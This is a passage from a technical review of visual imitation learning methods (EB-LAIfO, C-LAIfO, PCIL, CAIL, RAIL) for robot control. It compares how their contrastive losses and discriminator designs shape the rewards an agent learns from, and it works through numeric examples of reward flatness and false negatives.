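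Żołna and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such a limitation. If two features both separate expert from agent, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone which one matters, so a method needs further assumptions. TRAIL assumes that early frames contain little task behaviour, and DisentanGAIL assumes that random behaviour is comparable in both worlds. C-LAIfO builds its assumption into the choice of alterations, which requires no extra recordings from the expert's world.

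### Removing appearance from the input

A later method makes a different assumption: that changes in brightness over time contain most of what the agent needs. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, took the idea from event cameras, which record changes at each pixel instead of complete images. Their method, EB-LAIfO, simulates this with ordinary video. For each pixel, it compares the logarithm of the brightness in two consecutive frames and outputs:

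- +1 if the logarithm rose by at least a threshold C;
- −1 if it fell by at least C;
- 0 otherwise.

The logarithm makes the result independent of the overall light level. Suppose C is 0.2 and a pixel's brightness rises from 100 to 130. The logarithm rises by 0.26, which is more than C, so the output is +1. With half the light, the pixel goes from 50 to 65, and the logarithm rises by the same amount. The method is less robust to light that adds a constant. If every pixel gains 50, the change is from 150 to 180, and the logarithm rises by only 0.18, so the output is 0.

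A motionless robot would produce an empty image, so the method shifts one of the two frames by a pixel before comparing them. This makes the edges of stationary objects visible, which preserves the robot's posture. Sharp edges in the background can also become visible, so the input still depends partly on the scene's appearance.

EB-LAIfO is otherwise ordinary LAIfO, with no contrastive loss and no augmentation designed for a particular mismatch. Ramazzina and colleagues compared it directly with C-LAIfO. The first three rows below use the DeepMind Control Suite, with 500,000 steps and five seeds. The others are Adroit tasks, with 1 million steps and four seeds, and again include the sparse task reward.

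| Mismatch | C-LAIfO | EB-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 203 ± 78 | 898 ± 48 |
| Background | 441 ± 328 | 858 ± 108 |
| Floor | 123 ± 55 | 603 ± 271 |
| Door, lighting | 150 ± 5 | 111 ± 59 |
| Door, colour | 79 ± 81 | 106 ± 48 |
| Hammer, lighting | 99 ± 76 | 174 ± 10 |
| Hammer, colour | 118 ± 74 | 177 ± 9 |

EB-LAIfO's advantage on the control suite is large. C-LAIfO trained for only a quarter as many steps as in its original Full test, but even its original score of 509 is far below EB-LAIfO's 898. Giammarino is an author of both methods, so poor tuning of the baseline is less of a concern than usual. When only the colour of the robot's body differed, the final scores were closer, and EB-LAIfO's main advantage was faster learning.

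The Adroit results are mixed. C-LAIfO did better on the door with changed lighting. Ramazzina and colleagues describe EB-LAIfO as significantly better on the door with changed colours, but the 27-point difference has a standard error of about 47. On the hammer tasks, EB-LAIfO has a large lead after 1 million steps, but C-LAIfO reached 183 and 178 after 4 million steps in its original tests. EB-LAIfO therefore seems to learn the hammer tasks faster, but there is no clear evidence that it ends up better.

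EB-LAIfO also kept working when Ramazzina and colleagues added moderate noise to the brightness changes, which is relevant to real event cameras. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot. Its main weakness is that the conversion may discard information the agent needs when the task depends on appearance, such as picking up the red block and leaving the blue one.

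## How the methods differ in what the discriminator learns

PCIL, CAIL, C-LAIfO and the method of Jung and colleagues all apply a form of InfoNCE to agent data, but they build their training pairs differently and train their encoders with different additional losses.

| | PCIL | CAIL | Jung and colleagues | C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of input | Physical states | Camera images | Physical states and actions | Camera images |
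| Source of agent data | Replay buffer | Replay buffer | Latest 5,000 pairs from the current policy | Replay buffer |
| Anchor | Expert transition | View of an agent state | Prediction of the agent's next state | View of a stack of agent frames |
| Positives | Another expert transition | The anchor's other view and, with weight α, the expert states | The state that came next | The anchor's other view |
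| Negatives | Agent transitions | Views of other agent states and, with weight 1 − α, the expert states | States from other agent transitions | Views of other stacks |
| Losses that train the encoder | Contrastive loss, with a gradient penalty | Discriminator's loss and two contrastive losses | Discriminator's loss, InfoNCE and two swap losses | Contrastive loss and critic's loss |
| Reward | Cosine similarity to an expert transition | −log(1 − D) | Based on D, as in GAIL | −log(1 − D) |

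The positives determine what the encoder learns to ignore, and the negatives determine what it learns to tell apart. The other losses matter because they can restore information that the contrastive loss discards. (CAIL's critic may also train its encoder, but the published algorithm leaves this open.)

### What the encoder learns to ignore

A contrastive loss falls when the encoder maps both members of a positive pair to the same vector, so the encoder tends to discard whatever differs between them. Giammarino and colleagues therefore require both views of a frame to contain the same information about the task, but the loss does not enforce this.

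The same alteration can help in one task and hurt in another. For example, if a robot must learn to walk and the expert's videos are darker than the agent's images, the encoder should ignore brightness, as C-LAIfO trains it to do.

Now suppose the robot has to switch on a lamp. The expert always succeeds. The agent reaches for the switch exactly as the expert does but presses hard enough only half the time. The last frames of a success and a failure differ only in brightness. The table gives the GAIL reward for those frames with an ideal discriminator.

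| Last frame | Expert episodes | Agent episodes | Reward if the encoder keeps brightness | Reward if it ignores brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 100% | 50% | 1.10 (D = 2/3) | 0.69 (D = 1/2) |
| Lamp off | 0% | 50% | 0 (D = 0) | 0.69 (D = 1/2) |

With the second encoder, success and failure earn the same reward. More demonstrations would not help, because the vectors no longer contain the difference.

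Another loss might restore information about brightness, depending on the method. In CAIL, the discriminator's loss also trains the encoder. Brightness helps the discriminator tell expert from agent, so training would favour keeping it, and would do so just as strongly if the difference came only from the lighting in the room. In C-LAIfO, the discriminator's loss doesn't train the encoder. The critic's loss does, but the critic predicts a reward that no longer depends on brightness, so its loss wouldn't restore that information. C-LAIfO's tests with a robotic hand added a task reward, so the critic also had to predict whether the task succeeded, and for that it would need information about whether the lamp is on.

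*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured how thoroughly a contrastive loss can discard information, though on a different problem. It trained a teacher policy with access to privileged information, such as the positions of hidden objects, and transferred it to a student that had only a camera or other limited sensors. A teacher that relies on privileged information may behave in ways the student can't copy. RAIL's positive pairs therefore consist of the teacher's and the student's observations of the same state, which share only the information available to both.

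In one of Mammadov and colleagues' tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach a randomly selected corner, which only the teacher's observations reveal. After training, they froze the encoder and trained small networks to predict either the target corner or the agent's coordinates from the teacher's vectors. Accuracy was 25.4% for the corner, where guessing gives 25%, and 100% for the coordinates. The encoder had kept the coordinates, which were shared information, and apparently discarded the corner.

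That result depended on keeping the policy's gradient out of the encoder. When Mammadov and colleagues let the gradient reach the encoder, the teacher still always reached the corner, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. They conclude that the gradient brought the teacher's private information back into the vectors. C-LAIfO as it stands can't use the same safeguard, because it learned almost nothing without its critic's gradient. RAIL works without such a gradient, which Mammadov and colleagues attribute partly to two further losses. One limits how much a change in the encoder alters the policy's output, and the other directly raises the similarity of each positive pair.

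The loss on pair similarity matters because InfoNCE only requires a positive to be more similar to the anchor than the negatives are, so small differences within a pair can remain. Without this extra loss, the student's success rate fell from 100% to 66% in another grid world and from 98% to 78% in a 3D navigation task. If small differences can harm a policy this much, they may be a greater problem for a discriminator, since training rewards it for using any consistent difference between expert and agent. C-LAIfO has no comparable loss, so its vectors could still contain some trace of the lighting even when the contrastive loss is low.

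PCIL does not use altered copies, because Huang and colleagues considered them too weak a definition of similarity. But its positive pairs also train the encoder to ignore some differences, since any two expert transitions can form a pair, even if they come from different stages of the task. If the expert picks up a cup and puts it on a shelf, PCIL's loss pulls reaching for the cup and placing it toward the same vector. If the encoder merged them completely, an agent that repeatedly reached for the cup would receive as much reward as one that finished the task.

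PCIL's negatives counteract this. As the agent keeps reaching, the replay buffer fills with reaching movements, and the loss pushes these movements away from the expert's transitions, which lowers their reward. The encoder therefore doesn't have to represent progress from the start, but the reward reflects progress only after the agent has spent time on the wrong behaviour.

### Near-identical frames as negatives

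The replay losses in CAIL and C-LAIfO also push apart false negatives, which are pairs of nearly identical frames, such as the same posture in two strides.

The earlier InfoNCE example shows how strong this effect can be. The anchor had a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 and 0.0 to two negatives, with a temperature of 0.1. Suppose the first negative is really the same posture from another stride, and the encoder correctly gives it a similarity of 0.85.

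| Similarity of the first negative | exp(s/τ) | Probability of the positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 99.95% | 0.0005 |
| 0.85 | 4,915 | 62.2% | 0.47 |

The encoder has become more accurate, yet its loss is about a thousand times higher, and the gradient pushing this frame away from the anchor is about 1,100 times stronger. The other negative, which really is different from the anchor, now contributes 0.02% of the total push. At C-LAIfO's temperature of 1, the same change raises the loss only from 0.62 to 0.86 and strengthens the push on this frame by a factor of 1.7, so false negatives should matter much less in C-LAIfO.

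An anchor can have several false negatives in a full batch. Suppose a robot repeats its stride every 25 steps and the batch contains 128 agent states from this gait. About five of the other 127 states will be from the same point in the stride as the anchor, and with two views each, they give ten false negatives. If the encoder gives these ten the same similarity to the anchor as the true positive, the anchor's loss can't fall below log 11, or 2.40, however well the encoder separates the other views.

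To lower the loss further, the encoder has to use features that distinguish one stride from another, such as the pattern on the floor or a shadow. These features are unrelated to how well the robot walks. They may also differ between the demonstrations and the agent's images, in which case the contrastive loss would strengthen irrelevant features that make the discriminator accurate but its reward useless.

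Mammadov and colleagues encountered false negatives in their grid worlds, where observations often repeat exactly. In the task with the four corners, the student observes only the agent's position and its previous action. There are 81 positions and eight actions, so a batch of 512 samples comes from at most about 650 distinct observations and contains many duplicates. They therefore replaced the single positive with a multi-positive mask:

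P_ij = 1 if samples i and j have the same teacher observation or the same student observation, and 0 otherwise

For an anchor i, the loss becomes

L_i = −log [ Σ P_ij exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between the teacher's vector for sample i and the student's vector for sample j, and both sums run over all j. A second term does the same in the other direction, from student to teacher. The numerator now includes every sample that the mask marks as a duplicate, so the encoder gets credit for matching the anchor to any of them.

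If the mask marked the near-identical frame in the example above as a positive, the loss would drop from 0.47 to about 0.0001 and would no longer push that frame away. It would barely pull the frame closer either, because the masked loss adds up the positives' shares before taking the logarithm, so one close match is enough to make the loss small. The supervised contrastive loss in CAIL averages a separate term for each positive, so it would be 0.72 here and would pull the frame toward the anchor. The mask's milder effect seems preferable for false negatives, since the aim is only to stop pushing duplicates apart.

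The mask is harder to apply to camera images because it works only on identical observations, and two frames from different strides will almost never match pixel for pixel. Mammadov and colleagues used it only in their two grid worlds and report no grid-world run without it, so its contribution is unknown even there.

An extension could count two frames as positives when the distance between them is below a threshold, but it is unclear which distance to use. Pixel distance is unreliable because images of very different physical states can look almost alike. A threshold loose enough to remove most false negatives would also treat a near miss and a success as positives. Distances between the encoder's own vectors would carry over its current mistakes. A simulator could compare physical states directly, but a method that needs those states during training gives up some of the benefit of learning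 from images.

In RAIL's experiments on images, false negatives evidently didn't prevent a contrastive encoder from supporting good control of a repetitive movement. One experiment used a simulated running robot of which the student could see only half, and the method used ordinary InfoNCE without the mask. Mammadov and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 1,024, which should multiply the number of false negatives per anchor by about eight. The student's average return hardly changed, from 2,491 to 2,543. This doesn't prove that false negatives are harmless, because a larger batch also has more true negatives, and RAIL's loss on pair similarity may offset some of the damage.

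### Why an accurate discriminator can give a poor reward

A discriminator only has to separate expert samples from agent samples, but the agent needs a reward that is higher for its better states than for its worse ones. The next table gives made-up outputs for three agent states from a very confident discriminator and a less confident one.

| Agent state | Confident D | GAIL reward | Log-odds reward | Less confident D | GAIL reward |
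|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Stumbling | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Walking almost like the expert | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Both discriminators rank the states correctly, but with the confident one, walking well earns only 0.01 more per step than lying on the floor. If future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, this adds up to a difference of about 1 in the return, compared with 59 for the less confident discriminator. Errors in the critic could easily hide a difference of 1. With a lighting mismatch like the one described earlier, the reward can be the same in every state.

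The log-odds reward gives the three states clearly different values even with the confident discriminator, so the problem lies partly in the reward formula. Orsini and colleagues found that log-odds worked best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, but the GAIL reward was better on their two tasks with human demonstrations. They suggest that matching the human data exactly may have been impossible on those tasks, which would favour GAIL because the divergence it minimises has an upper limit. The divergence that corresponds to log-odds has no upper limit, so visiting even one state the expert never visits can carry an infinite penalty.

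Another option is to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Orsini and colleagues found that regularisers such as dropout and gradient penalties helped mainly on harder tasks. Without a regulariser, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

In one *TAD* experiment, a discriminator that received states and actions approached 99.8% accuracy within a few training steps. The task was to put an object on a plate with a simulated robot arm. The policy succeeded in 26.2% of 256 test episodes before adversarial training and in 25.4%, or two fewer episodes, after training on the GAIL reward.

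Flat rewards may not be the whole explanation. The success rate stayed at about 26% with a weaker discriminator that was 70% to 80% accurate, and also with one that used log-odds and received only joint positions. With that same design and a policy learning rate 25 times higher, the success rate reached 68.8%. The runs also differed in length and cover only one task, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the policy's training. They show that neither high nor moderate discriminator accuracy is sufficient. Short-lived gains during training are also weak evidence, because a control run with random rewards peaked at 42%.

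### A correct ranking with almost no range

A reward can also be nearly flat when the discriminator is barely better than chance. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) studied imitation in Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Their agent received the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs (12 numbers) and chose a velocity for its own peg. They trained GAIL for about 5 million steps and froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on agent samples exceeded 75%. Its overall accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%.

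To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took held-out expert transitions and varied only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's log-odds fell with every increase in distance, giving a Spearman correlation of −1.0. Rewarding the agent for keeping the peg near the ball is sensible, and the expert's own reward included a similar term.

But the log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to D between 0.50 and 0.52. Moving from the farthest distance to the nearest would raise the usual GAIL reward from 0.69 to 0.74. A Spearman correlation doesn't measure the size of this range, so it would also be −1.0 if the log-odds ranged from 0 to 9.

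The policy played poorly. It mostly drifted toward the centre, and about 20% of its episodes against a copy of itself ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning. However, it had a goals ratio of 1.36 in matches against the cloned policy.

Sohm and colleagues do not claim that the narrow range caused the poor play. They describe the test as an analysis of how sensitive the discriminator is to the state, not as evidence of a fundamental limitation of GAIL. The discriminator may have separated expert from agent by the size of the action alone, because the expert's velocity commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues also trained only one GAIL policy, so the reported spread reflects variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

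The difference in actions makes the result harder to interpret. An unrestricted discriminator could probably have used that difference to become almost perfect, so the low accuracy observed may be due to the rule that froze the discriminator when its accuracy exceeded 75%. That rule avoided the overconfidence in the first TAD run, but the resulting reward did not stop the agent from using speeds the expert never used.

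### What contrastive losses change

A contrastive loss doesn't guarantee a well-graded reward either. Huang and colleagues argue that PCIL's loss is a stronger constraint than ordinary classification, because thresholding a transition's similarity to an expert transition turns PCIL's encoder into a classifier. But the loss constrains how close expert transitions are to one another and to the agent's transitions. It doesn't specify which agent transitions should earn more reward.

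In the earlier PCIL example, the positive had a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, all 128 agent transitions had 0.1, and the loss was 0.001. Suppose a second encoder is identical except that it gives the better half of the agent's transitions a similarity of 0.3. Its reward is more useful because it separates better transitions from worse ones, but its loss is higher, at 0.013. Training on the loss alone would slightly favour the first encoder, which rewards all the agent's transitions equally. If PCIL's reward does reflect how good the agent's transitions are in practice, something other than the loss must be responsible, perhaps the gradient penalty or the tendency of networks to give similar inputs similar outputs.

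The loss on replay data in CAIL and C-LAIfO separates agent states from one another, which a graded reward requires, but the two methods use it for nearly opposite purposes. Wang and colleagues want CAIL's encoder to distinguish more states, because a discriminator can't give different rewards to two postures with the same vector. Giammarino and colleagues want C-LAIfO's encoder to ignore lighting, so that the discriminator can't rely on it.

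These aims are compatible, since an ideal encoder would give different vectors to a stumble and a stride, and the same vector to an expert's stride and an agent's stride. The negatives in the replay loss contribute to the first property, and the alterations contribute to the second if they cover the visual differences between expert and agent. But the loss also pushes two good strides apart, just as it separates a stride from a stumble, so the discriminator must still learn which differences deserve a reward.

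The test from the Klask study could show whether the discriminator succeeds. In a simulator, one could render a walking robot at a series of torso heights, with everything else fixed, and compare the rewards from discriminators trained with and without the replay loss. The order of the rewards would matter, and their range would need to be large relative to the critic's errors.
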